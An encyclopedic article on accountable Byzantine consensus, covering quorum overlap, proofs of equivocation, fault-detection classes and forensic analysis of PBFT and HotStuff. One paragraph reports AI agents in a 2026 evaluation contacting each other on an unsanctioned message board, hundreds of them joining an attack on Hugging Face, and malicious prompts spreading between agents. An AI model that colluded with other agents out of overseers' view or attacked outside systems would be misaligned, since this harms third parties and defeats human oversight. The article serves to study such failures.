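# Accountable Byzantine consensus and the identification of misbehaving participants

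## Agreement among untrusted participants and what breaks beyond one third

Accountable Byzantine consensus is a family of methods that let a group of computers keep one shared record even if some members are broken, hacked or dishonest. If the record splits into contradictory versions anyway, the members' own signed messages prove who broke the rules. Researchers worked out much of the theory of Byzantine consensus around 1980, with reliable control computers and missile defence in mind. Its best-known users today are blockchains, shared ledgers whose operators do not trust one another. Accountability matters once more members misbehave than the protocol can tolerate, and it builds on the earlier theory, particularly the arithmetic behind the one-third limit.

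### The agreement problem

In the simplest form of the problem, n participants (papers also call them processes, nodes, replicas or validators) each start with an input value and exchange messages over a network to reach a single decision. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, lists three requirements: every honest participant eventually stops with an output; all honest participants output the same value; and if they all started with the same value, they output that value. A participant has a Byzantine fault when it departs from the protocol in any way, whether through a software error, a break-in or its owner's intent. The fault threshold, t, is the largest number of faults under which the protocol keeps its guarantees, and f is the number that actually occur.

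*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that majority voting among three processors, which engineers had assumed could tolerate one faulty processor, fails when that processor sends inconsistent information to the other two. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about an army, in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

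Suppose one of a commander and two lieutenants is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that he received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, and since he must obey the commander if the commander is loyal, he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, if the commander is the traitor and told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Roughgarden (2021) explains that an honest participant can work out that one of the other two is faulty, but either could be framing the other. Without signatures, a group needs at least 3t+1 members to reach agreement despite t traitors.

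A working system has to make many decisions in a row. The usual method is state machine replication, in which every participant runs the same deterministic program from the same starting state and applies the same commands in the same order, so all the copies stay identical. The group must therefore agree on the order of commands, which forms a growing list called a log or ledger. The system should guarantee both safety and liveness. Safety means that no two correct participants decide conflicting things. For logs, *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) expresses this as the condition that, of any two correct participants' logs, one is always a prefix of the other. Liveness means that decisions keep coming, so that a valid command eventually enters the log.

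### Signatures and equivocation

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Lamport and colleagues revisited the three-general case with signed orders. The treacherous commander again signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. The lieutenants forward what they received, so each holds two contradictory orders signed by the commander. Only the commander could have produced those signatures, so both lieutenants know that the commander is the traitor. They also hold the same set of orders, so they act alike if they use the same fixed rule to choose from it.

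A participant equivocates when it signs two statements that the protocol forbids it to sign together. Without signatures, sending conflicting messages makes the three-general problem unsolvable, but conflicting messages that are signed incriminate their sender. Lamport and colleagues' signed-message algorithm tolerates any number of traitors, but it needs a network with a known limit on delay so that a lieutenant can tell when no more messages will arrive.

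### Why the one-third limit returns

The internet does not guarantee that messages arrive within a known time. Outages and attacks can delay them for unpredictable periods, so a participant that hears nothing from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or its messages are late. If message delays never become bounded, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one participant may crash.

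Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), defined the model between these extremes that most later work uses. Under partial synchrony, messages may be delayed for any length of time until the global stabilisation time, after which every message arrives within a fixed bound. This time eventually comes, but no participant knows when. Protocols for this model are designed to stay safe at all times and to provide liveness once the network has settled. Blockchain writers call this kind of safety finality. Neu, Tas and Tse, in *Accountable Safety Implies Finality* (2023), define a protocol as having finality against f faults if it stays safe under partial synchrony with f faulty participants. A merchant can act on a final decision, for instance by shipping goods, without fear that a later network failure will undo it. Longest-chain protocols instead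 keep adding entries during an outage and may have to discard some of them later.

Under partial synchrony, a group needs at least 3t + 1 participants to tolerate t faulty ones, even with signatures. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which introduced one of the first protocols fast enough for real services, explains why. Up to t of the n participants may be faulty and never answer, so a correct participant must be able to proceed after hearing from n − t. But the t silent participants may be correct and have slow connections, in which case t of those that answered may be faulty. Answers from correct participants must still outnumber those from faulty ones, so n − 2t must exceed t, which means n must exceed 3t.

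Other published limits do not contradict the one-third limit. Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, trace the differences largely to the clients, the people and programs that read the record without helping to decide it. With a known delay bound, a protocol can tolerate 99% faulty participants if its clients watch constantly and relay what they see to each other. If clients only listen, or check only occasionally, the best possible figure is 49%. If the delay bound may fail temporarily, the limit is one third whatever the clients do.

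### Four participants and quorums of three

The smallest useful case has four participants, A, B, C and D, of which at most one is faulty (n = 4, t = 1). Suppose they keep a payment ledger. Two payments, X and Y, spend the same coin, so the ledger may contain only one of them. Each participant may sign only one value per round. A value wins when three of the four participants sign it, or in general 2t+1 of 3t+1. A set of that many participants is a quorum, and their signatures together are a quorum certificate.

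Suppose first that only D is faulty. A and B saw X first and sign it, C saw Y first and signs Y, and D signs both. X now has three signatures (A, B and D) and wins. Y has two (C and D), and could get a third only if A or B signed a second time, which a correct participant never does. In general, two certificates contain six signatures, so at least two of the four participants must have signed both. Only D is willing to sign twice, so two conflicting certificates cannot exist. D also cannot halt the group by staying silent, because A, B and C make a quorum on their own, though they may need another round if they first signed different values.

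Now suppose C and D are both faulty, one more than the threshold allows. A network failure cuts A off from B, but A and B can still reach C and D. C and D send A their signatures on X and send B their signatures on Y.

| Participant | Signed X | Signed Y |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | yes | no |
| B (correct) | no | yes |
| C (faulty) | yes | yes |
| D (faulty) | yes | yes |

A holds a valid certificate for X from {A, C, D}. It has heard nothing from B, but because B may have crashed, A must proceed with three participants under the protocol. B holds a valid certificate for Y from {B, C, D}. A decides X and B decides Y, so the same coin is spent twice. A and B both acted correctly and could not have noticed anything wrong at the time.

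When the connection returns, A and B compare certificates. Only C and D appear in both. Each signed both X and Y in the same round, which the protocol forbids, so the two certificates together prove that C and D misbehaved. Any outsider with the four public keys can check this proof without trusting A or B and without knowing how many participants were honest.

For any t, two quorums of 2t+1 drawn from 3t+1 participants share at least 2(2t+1) − (3t+1) = t+1 members. If at most t participants are faulty, at least one member of that overlap is correct and refuses to sign twice, so the group is safe. If conflicting certificates do exist, every member of the overlap has signed both, which identifies at least t+1 culprits. Almost everything in accountable consensus builds on this overlap. Neu and colleagues use it directly, adding a round of signatures to an existing protocol so that any two conflicting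 records expose at least t+1 double-signers.

The figure t+1 is a minimum, so some faulty participants may not be identified. In a group of seven with t = 2, quorums have five members, and any two quorums share at least three. If four participants are faulty, three can sign two conflicting values while the fourth signs only one and looks like a correct participant.

Dwork and colleagues proved the one-third bound with a similar construction. They divided a group of at most 3t participants into three parts of at most t each. The middle part is faulty, and messages between the outer two arrive too late to affect their decisions. The middle part behaves towards each outer part as though the other had crashed, and the two outer parts decide differently. Causing this disagreement takes at most t faults in a group of that size, but t+1 in a group of 3t+1.

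A designer can move the limit by changing the quorum size. Any two quorums of q participants out of n share at least 2q − n members, so the group stays safe while f is below 2q − n. It can keep deciding only while f is at most n − q. Requiring all four signatures in the example would keep the ledger consistent even with three faulty participants, but any one of the four could then stop it by switching off. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden state that, in general, a protocol can be safe against any share of faults below α and live against any share below β only if α + 2β is at most 1. If α and β are equal, each can be at most one third.

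Blame is also easier to assign in the example than in real protocols because everything happens in a single round. Real protocols change leaders and start new rounds when progress stalls, and a correct participant may sign X in one round and Y in a later one if it has received evidence that enough others were free to switch. Two conflicting certificates from different rounds still have signers in common, but signing both doesn't prove that a participant misbehaved. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, found that whether the culprits can be identified in such cases depends on small implementation details that don't affect a protocol's ordinary safety or speed.

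### Acts, omissions and shared mistakes

C and D in the example committed faults of commission, meaning they did something the protocol forbids, and they left signed evidence of it. They could also have done harm without leaving evidence. If both stop sending, A and B collect two signatures but never get the third they need, so the ledger stays consistent but stops growing. This is a fault of omission, a failure to send or receive what the protocol requires, and A's only evidence that C was silent is its own word. C may answer that it did send, or that A is the one refusing to listen. An outsider who hears both, like Lieutenant 1, cannot tell which of them is at fault.

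Partial synchrony makes the difficulty worse, because Dwork and colleagues' model deliberately does not count a late or lost message as a fault. This choice is sensible because, as Castro and Liskov pointed out in criticising earlier systems, if slow members are treated as faulty, an attacker can delay the messages of correct participants until the group expels them. Safety and liveness are therefore asymmetric in the single-round example, where participants must sign twice to break safety but can break liveness by staying silent.

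A proof of guilt does not establish motive. A double signature shows that a participant's key signed two conflicting statements, but a thief or a software bug can cause that as easily as a dishonest owner. The fault threshold has a related weakness because it is only useful if faults do not all occur at once. Castro and Liskov assumed that participants fail independently, and recommended different software, administrators and passwords to make that assumption true.

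Running different software does not always prevent participants from making the same error. On 24 February 2025, shortly after an upgrade to Holesky, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, three separately developed programs (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) accepted the same invalid block. The chain split in two, although nobody had attacked it. Seri-Levi, in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, traces the error to one misconfigured contract address. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet*, safeguards that protect participants from penalties for conflicting signatures made the repair harder, and after about a week participation had risen to only 53%, short of the 66% that finality required.

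Populations of AI agents raise the same problem. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them made contact on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attackers were a small share of the agents launched but well over half of those in contact. The agents were not running an agreement protocol, so the one-third bound does not apply to them directly, but the episode makes it hard to assume that bad agents will be few. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of bad agents can also grow, because a malicious prompt can spread from agent to agent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*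 (2026) warns that agents built on one family of models may fail in the same way. In the experiments of *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement among language-model agents collapse. Anyone who relies on a limit on the number of bad agents should therefore expect it to fail at some point, and needs to know whether the surviving records can show which agents misbehaved and whether that knowledge can help stop them.

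## What counts as proof that a participant misbehaved

It was easy to prove that C and D misbehaved because each had signed two values in one round. Other misconduct is harder to prove. A participant may send a message that would have been correct in other circumstances, ignore a request, or give two neighbours different accounts, with each neighbour accepting the one it receives. The definitions that consensus protocols use today grew out of earlier research on accountability in distributed systems in general.

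### Signed logs, witnesses and replay

In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) described a system for catching faulty computers in networks that no single organisation controls. They tested it on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a system that relays data to many receivers. In their simplest example, each server has ten units of a resource, such as storage, to lend. It grants a client's request if it has enough units left, and the client later releases them. A dishonest server could lend eight units to one client and five to another at the same time. Each grant looks correct to the client that receives it, so the clients can discover the fault only by comparing their grants.

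PeerReview gives participants reliable records to compare. Every participant keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. For each entry, it computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. The sender includes an authenticator with each message, which is a signed statement of its latest entry's number and fingerprint. The receiver returns its own authenticator with the acknowledgement. Each side then holds a signed commitment to the other's entire log up to that point.

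Each participant also has witnesses, other members of the network that check it. Anyone who receives an authenticator forwards it to the sender's witnesses. Periodically, a witness requests the part of the log between the oldest and newest authenticators it holds and recomputes the fingerprints. If the dishonest server keeps a separate log for each client, each showing correct conduct, no single chain contains both sets of fingerprints, so the server's own signatures prove that it kept two logs. If the server keeps one log, the witness starts a reference copy of the server's software from a saved state, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares its outputs with those in the log. The reference copy would not have lent thirteen units, so the difference proves the fault, and anyone else can repeat the check. Replay works only if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always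 produce the same outputs, which is difficult for AI agents.

Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between exposing a participant and suspecting it. A correct participant permanently exposes another when it holds proof of misbehaviour. If a participant does not respond to a message or hand over its log, the others can only suspect it, because the network may have delayed the request or the reply. The witnesses pass on the unanswered challenge, and the others can refuse to deal with the suspect until it responds, which ends the suspicion. The system guarantees that correct participants are never exposed and that any suspicion of them eventually ends. It also guarantees that if a detectable fault affects a correct participant, every correct participant will eventually expose or permanently suspect the culprit or a faulty accomplice.

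These guarantees require that each participant or at least one of its witnesses be correct. If up to a third of 1,000 participants may be faulty, each participant therefore needs 334 witnesses. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, 17 are enough if the group accepts a one in 100,000 chance that some participant has only faulty witnesses. If the group must detect every fault, traffic grows with the square of the group's size, which limited the system to hundreds of participants. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault reduces the traffic sharply.

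Even a perfect log cannot prove some kinds of misconduct. A faulty weather station may report a light breeze as a gale, and nothing in its messages shows that the reading was false. Participants can also do harm without breaking the rules. If a storage network lets users offer any amount of space, including none, a freeloader who offers none has complied with the protocol. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on the consensus protocol Tendermint, apply the same principle to consensus. Deviating means breaking a rule, so nobody has grounds to accuse a participant who defeats a protocol's purpose without breaking one.

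### Which faults can be detected

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), asked what any system of this kind could detect if its members reason only from messages they can authenticate. In one of their examples, two senders each choose a number from 1 to 10, and a third participant adds the numbers and reports the total to a fourth. If the reported total is 23, at least one of the first three participants is faulty, because the correct total cannot exceed 20. The fourth cannot tell which one, because the adder may have made up the total or a sender may have sent a number above 10.

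Haeberlen and Kuznetsov treat detection as a process of elimination. Each authenticated message rules out some possible histories of the system. The correct participants can blame a set of suspects once they have ruled out every history in which all the suspects followed the protocol. A fault belongs to one of four classes, depending on which histories the correct participants can rule out.

| Class of fault | What the correct participants could establish by pooling their knowledge | Detectable? |
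|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Nothing, because all they saw fits a history without faults | No |
| Ambiguous | Somebody is faulty, but perhaps none of the suspects | No |
| Omission | A suspect is faulty, if they also take into account messages that never came | Yes, as a suspicion |
| Commission | A suspect is faulty, judging only by messages that participants did send or receive | Yes, with proof |

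The impossibility proofs for the first two classes each compare two histories that the correct participants cannot tell apart. In one history a suspect is faulty, and in the other every suspect is correct. A detector would have to use the same information to accuse a suspect in the first history and clear them all in the second.

An omission can only be suspected, because the missing message may still arrive, and this also means that detecting it takes more messages. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov count the messages that correct participants must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original protocol. If up to f participants may be faulty, this number is f + 2 for commission faults and 3f + 4 for omissions. Requiring all correct participants to accuse the same culprits doesn't change the number for commission faults, but it raises the number for omissions to (n − 1)² when more than about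 half of the n participants may be faulty. In a group of 100 with up to 60 faulty participants, the three numbers are 62, 184 and 9,801.

A consensus protocol can therefore offer proof after a disagreement only if causing the disagreement requires commission faults. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues proved in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* that when a protocol that tolerates t faults loses safety in a network without a dependable delay bound, at least t + 1 participants have committed commission faults. To see why, suppose at most t had. Any other faulty participant would have sent only messages that a correct one might have sent, and its missing messages might just be late. The same disagreement could then happen with at most t faulty participants, which contradicts the protocol's guarantee.

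Civit and colleagues also proved that an irrevocable accusation must be based on a commission fault, since otherwise the accused might be correct but slow. They criticize PeerReview because it leaves some malicious participants permanently suspected without ever convicting them.

Even among commission faults, some are easier to prove than others. Civit and colleagues divide them into equivocation and evasion. An equivocator's conflicting messages are enough to prove its fault. A participant commits an evasion fault when it sends a message without first receiving the messages that would justify it, and proving this requires knowing what it had received. A protocol can address this by making participants attach the messages they relied on. If the adder in the earlier example had to forward both signed numbers with its total, the fourth participant could see whether a sender had exceeded the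 limit or the adder had got the sum wrong. But the attached messages may need attachments of their own, which can make messages very long.

### Proof of guilt

Under the modern definition, a set of messages proves a participant guilty if the protocol has no possible execution in which that participant is correct and all those messages occur. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden allow the set to include any messages that correct participants received. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (Komatovic, Lewis-Pye and colleagues, 2025) allows only messages that the accused signed.

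In the four-participant example, C's signatures on X and Y together prove that C misbehaved, but only because both come from the same round. Either signature alone is not proof, because a correct participant might have signed X or Y.

Accountability goes further, because it promises that such proofs will be available when the group disagrees. It has three requirements:

- **Completeness:** a disagreement yields evidence against enough culprits, usually t + 1.
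- **Soundness:** the evidence never implicates a correct participant.
- **Verifiability:** an outsider can check the evidence without trusting whoever presents it.

A method for identifying misbehavior needs to be both sound and complete, because it could be sound by accusing nobody or complete by accusing everybody. Neu and colleagues combine the two properties in their definition of accountable safety. A protocol has accountable safety with resilience f_a if, after any safety violation, an investigator can identify at least f_a participants who broke the protocol and will not identify any honest one, except with negligible probability. The investigator works from the messages that led two clients to accept conflicting ledgers. In the four-participant example, f_a is 2.

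Verifiability depends on signatures. Some protocols save computing time by authenticating votes with codes that the sender and receiver calculate from a shared secret key. The receiver knows who sent the vote but cannot prove it to anyone else, because the receiver could have calculated the code too. If the four participants had used such codes, A might report votes for X from A, C and D, while B reported votes for Y from B, C and D. A and C may be faulty and have invented D's vote for X, or B and D may be faulty and have invented C's vote for Y. The two explanations have no culprit in common, so an investigator cannot safely blame anyone. Sheng and colleagues used this kind of argument to show that a version of Castro and Liskov's protocol with unsigned votes cannot produce proof that any particular participant misbehaved.

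The type of signature matters too. A threshold signature merges many votes into one short signature, which anyone can check against a single public key. The merged signature proves that a quorum existed but, as Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out, it no longer shows who signed, so an investigator cannot compare the members of two quorums. Sheng and colleagues therefore assume a combined signature that comes with a list of its signers.

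### Forensic support

Accountable safety does not specify how many records an investigator has to collect, but Sheng and colleagues' definition of forensic support does. A protocol has (m, k, d)-forensic support if an investigator with the message records of k correct participants can prove the guilt of at least d faulty ones. The guarantee applies when two correct participants have decided differently and the number of faulty participants is more than t but at most m. A protocol is better for investigators if m and d are large and k is small.

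For a group of 3t + 1 participants, the best possible triple is (2t, 1, t + 1). With four participants this is (2, 1, 2), so if two are faulty, the records of one correct participant are enough to convict both. In the single-round example, an investigator who has seen both decisions and their certificates does not need those records, because the certificates already contain the double signatures of C and D. The records are needed when the conflicting decisions come from different rounds.

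The limit on m comes from the size of a quorum. If 2t + 1 participants are faulty, they form a quorum by themselves and can hide the incriminating messages from every correct participant. With at most 2t faults, every quorum includes a correct participant who can serve as a witness. Neu and colleagues' definition of accountable safety has no such limit, so a protocol may have strong forensic support without meeting every definition of accountability.

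### Holding the proof and agreeing on the culprits

The evidence that a participant misbehaved can be split between others, so that no one holds the whole proof. For example, A may decide X with a certificate that includes C's signature on X, while B decides Y with a certificate that includes C's signature on Y. Neither can prove that C misbehaved until they exchange certificates. Komatovic and colleagues' definition of accountability allows for this by requiring only that the messages of the two participants who disagree, taken together, contain the proofs.

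Even after some exchange of evidence, correct participants may have different lists of culprits. Consider a group of seven with t = 2 and quorums of five, in which participants 1, 2 and 3 are correct and the other four are faulty. The faulty members arrange for the correct ones to receive these certificates:

| Holder | Value | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | X | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| Participant 2 | X | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |
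| Participant 3 | Y | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If 1 and 3 compare certificates, they convict 4, 5 and 6. If 2 and 3 compare theirs, they convict 5, 6 and 7. Both lists are sound and contain the promised t + 1 names, but a participant acting only on the first would go on working with 7, and one acting only on the second would go on working with 4. Correct participants who pass on everything they receive will eventually have the same evidence, but while delays are unbounded, none of them can know that it has seen everything.

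Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden state that their definition of accountability does not include consensus on a set of culprits, so a group that wants to remove the culprits needs a further procedure to agree on whom to remove. The strongest definition compared below, from *BlueBottle* (2025), includes this agreement. *BlueBottle* describes a blockchain design in which a separate set of participants, the guards, monitors the main group.

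| Definition | Who can convict the culprits | Agreement on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden | All correct participants, if they pool their messages | No |
| Komatovic and colleagues | The two participants who disagree, if they pool their messages | No |
| Sheng and colleagues | An investigator with the records of k correct participants | No |
| Civit and colleagues | Every correct participant | No |
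| *BlueBottle* | Every honest guard | Yes, within a fixed time after an honest party notices the violation |

### Why accountable safety implies finality

Neu and colleagues proved that any protocol whose accountable safety has resilience f + 1 also has finality against f faults, so it stays safe even during a network outage. This follows immediately if an investigator can always find f + 1 culprits after a disagreement during an outage, because a disagreement caused by only f faulty participants would leave too few culprits to find. But the theorem assumes only that the investigator can find f + 1 culprits on a perfect network, where every message arrives instantly. A designer who wants accountability only on a perfect network must therefore still build a protocol that stays safe during outages.

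The proof for four participants assumes, for contradiction, that an investigator can always find two culprits when the network delivers messages instantly, yet D alone can break safety during an outage. In the first scenario, D does so while A, B and C follow the protocol. Messages arrive late, and two clients end up with conflicting ledgers.

The clients could see the same messages in three other histories, all on an instant network. D behaves as before in each of them. Only A is honest in the first, only B in the second, and only C in the third. The other two participants are D's accomplices, who follow the protocol except that they pretend messages arrived as late as in the outage and hold back their own messages to the honest participant to match. Because the clients see the same messages in all four histories, their ledgers conflict every time. The investigator must name two culprits,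 so at least one of them must be A, B or C. But that participant is honest in one of the three histories, where the evidence is exactly the same, so the investigator risks convicting an honest participant, which accountable safety forbids. Knowing that the network was instant does not help, because it was instant in all three histories.

The theorem connects accountability to older limits on fault tolerance. Neu and colleagues use it to derive a bound that Sheng and colleagues had proved separately. No protocol can guarantee that it will identify f_a culprits and also stay live against f_l faults if 2f_l + f_a > n. For example, a group of four can guarantee that it will identify two culprits and still keep working with one member silent. If it must identify three, a single silent member can stop it.

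Accountable safety does not ensure that a protocol recovers after an outage. Neu and colleagues show this with an extra round of signatures that they add to an existing protocol. In that round, each participant signs only the first entry it sees confirmed at each position in the ledger. Suppose there are four participants, A, B, C and D, of which only D is faulty, and an entry needs three signatures. During an outage, D can cause A to sign entry X and B to sign entry Y for the same position. Neither will later sign the other's entry. If C also signs X, D can withhold the third signature, and the ledger stays stuck after the network has recovered.

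The converse of the theorem also fails, because a protocol can have finality without accountable safety. Neu and colleagues' example is a variant of the HotStuff consensus protocol that Sheng and colleagues analysed. It is safe and live under partial synchrony with up to t faults. If more than t participants are faulty and the group disagrees, an investigator can convict at most one of them, even with the records of every correct participant. Votes in this variant do not identify the earlier certificate the voter relied on, so an investigator cannot tell an unjustified vote from a legitimate one. Adding this information to each vote raises the number of provable culprits from one to t + 1.

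## Tracing a disagreement to its culprits in existing protocols

Sheng and colleagues examined the forensic support of several designs, including the HotStuff variant that hides all but one culprit. They studied PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol, and HotStuff, a later protocol that needs less communication to change the leader. They also studied VABA, which needs no bound on message delays; Algorand, which picks a small random committee for each step; and LibraBFT, a version of HotStuff built for Diem, a cryptocurrency that Facebook supported. The table gives their results for groups of 3t + 1 participants.

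| Protocol | Provable culprits | Correct participants' records needed | Most faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signed votes | t + 1 | 1 | 2t |
| VABA | t + 1 | 1 | 2t |
| HotStuff, votes give the earlier certificate's round number | t + 1 | 1 | 2t |
| LibraBFT | t + 1 | 1 | n − 2 |
| HotStuff, votes give the earlier certificate's hash | t + 1 | t + 1 | 2t |
| HotStuff, votes give nothing about the earlier certificate | 1 | 2t | t + 1 |
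| PBFT with unsigned votes | 0 | None suffice | None |
| Algorand | 0 | None suffice | None |

The three versions of HotStuff and the two versions of PBFT are all safe and live with up to t faults, so the differences between versions of each protocol appear only after a failure.

### Signed PBFT, step by step

PBFT runs in numbered rounds, which most papers call views, and each round has its own leader. In the signed version that Sheng and colleagues analyse, a round has four steps:

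1. The leader proposes a value and attaches evidence that the others may safely support it.
2. Each participant that accepts the proposal signs a prepare vote. The leader combines 2t + 1 of these votes into a prepare certificate and sends it to everyone.
3. A participant that receives the prepare certificate locks on the value, which means that it records the value, the round and the certificate. It then signs a commit vote.
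4. The leader combines 2t + 1 commit votes into a commit certificate. Any participant that receives this certificate decides the value.

If a round stalls, the participants move to the next one and send its leader signed reports of their current locks. The new leader waits for 2t + 1 reports, which together form a status certificate, and must propose the value of the most recent lock among them. If no report contains a lock, the leader may propose its own value. The leader sends the status certificate with the proposal so that everyone can check the choice. A participant with a lock on one value may vote for another only if the status certificate justifies the change.

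With at most t faults, these rules prevent conflicting decisions in different rounds. If a participant has decided X, then 2t + 1 participants signed commit votes for X, and at least t + 1 of them are correct and hold locks on X. The next status certificate contains reports from 2t + 1 participants, so at least one comes from a correct participant with a lock on X, and the new leader has to propose X again. A faulty participant cannot invent a newer lock, because a lock includes its prepare certificate, but it can report an older lock or claim to have none. If enough participants do this, the group can reach a conflicting decision.

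If both decisions come from the same round, the two commit certificates expose the double-signers, as in the single-round example.

### When the decisions come from different rounds

Suppose C and D are the faulty members of the four-participant group. In round 1 the leader proposes X. B is offline, but A, C and D lock on X and sign commit votes, and A decides X. Then A goes offline and B returns. B leads round 2 and truthfully reports that it has no lock, while C and D falsely report the same. With three reports of no lock, B may propose any value, and it proposes Y. B, C and D vote for Y, and B decides it.

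C and D signed both commit certificates, but this does not prove that both are guilty. The same two certificates could exist if A and D were faulty and C were correct. In that case, A and D report to B in round 2 that they have no locks, and C's truthful report arrives too late to be included. B proposes Y with a status certificate that contains no lock. C checks the certificate, finds that the rules allow C to abandon X, and votes for Y.

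| | If C and D are faulty | If A and D are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commit votes for X in round 1 | A, C, D | A, C, D |
| Reported having no lock in round 2 | B, C, D | A, B, D |
| Signed commit votes for Y in round 2 | B, C, D | B, C, D |
| Signed for X, then reported no lock | C, D | A, D |

A correct participant locks on X before it signs a commit vote for X, so it cannot report in the next round that it has no lock. Anyone who signed both a commit vote for X and a no-lock report in the status certificate is therefore guilty. Each group of signers has 2t + 1 members, so at least t + 1 participants belong to both.

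If many rounds pass between the two decisions, the investigator has to find the status certificate from the first round after the decision on X in which another value gained a prepare certificate. Later status certificates are less useful because correct participants may have legitimately changed their locks by then.

In Sheng and colleagues' procedure, the investigator sends every participant the two round numbers and the value decided first. Each participant searches its stored proposals for one made between those rounds. The most recent lock in the proposal's status certificate must be on a different value and no newer than the first decision. The investigator then compares the senders of the reports in that certificate with the signers of the first commit certificate. If the status certificate contains two conflicting locks from the same round, the investigator instead compares the signers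 of the two locks' prepare certificates, since anyone who signed both voted twice in that round.

One correct participant's records are enough for the proof because, with at most 2t faults, at least one correct participant voted on the proposal and kept a copy. The proof grows with the number of participants. For 100 participants, the status certificate contains 67 reports.

An earlier paper on Polygraph, a protocol designed for accountability, argued that PBFT is not accountable and could not become so without significant changes. Sheng and colleagues reply that the Polygraph paper defines accountability narrowly, because it requires the two participants who disagree to find the culprits by themselves. A participant may decide Y after receiving only the commit certificate, and would then need someone else's copy of the status certificate. The two papers agree about what PBFT does but differ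 on whether an investigator may ask the other participants for help.

None of this works in the version of PBFT with unsigned votes, because their receivers could have forged them.

### What a HotStuff vote records

A new PBFT leader has to send 2t + 1 lock reports to every participant, so traffic grows with the square of the group's size. In HotStuff, the new leader collects a similar set of reports but forwards only the most recent prepare certificate among them, so traffic grows in proportion to the group's size. HotStuff also adds a round of voting between the prepare and commit votes, and participants lock only after that extra vote succeeds. A participant locked on X may vote for Y if the leader's proposal includes a certificate for Y from a later round than the lock.

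This saving removes the status certificate, which is the evidence used to convict culprits in PBFT, so the investigator has to use the prepare votes instead. Suppose the group decided X, and consider the first later round in which a different value, Y, gained a prepare certificate. At least t + 1 participants signed both that certificate and the commit certificate for X. They were locked on X, and no newer certificate for Y existed to release them, so they broke the voting rule. But to prove this, the investigator must show that this was the first such round. Whether that is possible depends on what each vote records about the certificate in the leader's proposal.

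The weakest variant records nothing. Suppose that A, C and D signed commit votes for X in round 1, that B, C and D did the same for Y in round 3, and that D led both later rounds. Two histories fit these facts:

- C and D are faulty. In round 3 they ignored their locks on X and voted for Y without any justification.
- A and D are faulty. In round 2 they ignored their locks and, with B's vote, created a prepare certificate for Y. D kept it from B but showed it to C in round 3, and C correctly switched to Y.

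B voted for Y in round 2 in both histories and cannot tell whether D ever collected enough votes for a certificate. If C and D are guilty, investigators would have to convict C using the records of A and B, the correct participants. But the same records could exist in the second history, where C is correct, so investigators cannot use them to convict C. Only D is faulty in both histories, which is why Sheng and colleagues find that investigators can convict at most one participant when t + 1 are faulty. When t + 2 are faulty, investigators cannot be sure of convicting anyone.

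In the strongest variant, every prepare vote includes the round number of the certificate it relied on. If C's vote for Y lists round 1 or earlier, that vote and C's commit vote for X together prove that C misbehaved. If it lists round 2, the investigator looks for the round 2 certificate, which proves that A and D misbehaved. The proof is much smaller than PBFT's because it doesn't include a status certificate.

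HotStuff's original description matches the remaining variant, in which each vote contains a hash of the earlier certificate. The hash does not reveal the certificate's round number, so the investigator also needs the leader's proposal, which contains the certificate itself. One correct participant may have kept only the prepare certificate and another only the proposal. A quorum of 2t + 1 participants received each item, so at most t lack any given one, and the records of any t + 1 correct participants must together include both.

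Sheng and colleagues found that HotStuff's original voting rule was loose enough that their procedure could convict a correct participant, even when votes recorded the round number. Suppose a correct participant signs a commit vote for X in round 5 and, after seeing valid evidence, locks on Y in round 6. In round 7 the leader proposes Y again but attaches an old certificate from round 4. The original rule allows a participant to vote for any proposal that matches its lock, so the participant votes for Y, and its vote records the number 4. An investigator who compares the votes from rounds 5 and 7 would conclude that the participant had abandoned X based on a certificate older than its lock.

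The corrected rule requires a leader who proposes a participant's locked value to attach a certificate from the same round as the lock. HotStuff is equally safe and live without this check, so nobody testing for ordinary failures would have noticed that it was missing.

LibraBFT votes also contain a hash, but one record is enough to identify the culprits. The hash covers a whole block of transactions and the earlier certificate. A participant cannot vote or decide until it has the block, so a correct participant that has decided holds the full chain of blocks and the certificates in them.

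Sheng and colleagues built a tool for Diem that stores certificates and searches them for culprits. To test it, they ran two copies of some participants under the same identity, one on each side of a divided network. This produced conflicts only within a single round, so they had to add a way to drop selected types of message to create the harder case of conflicts across rounds.

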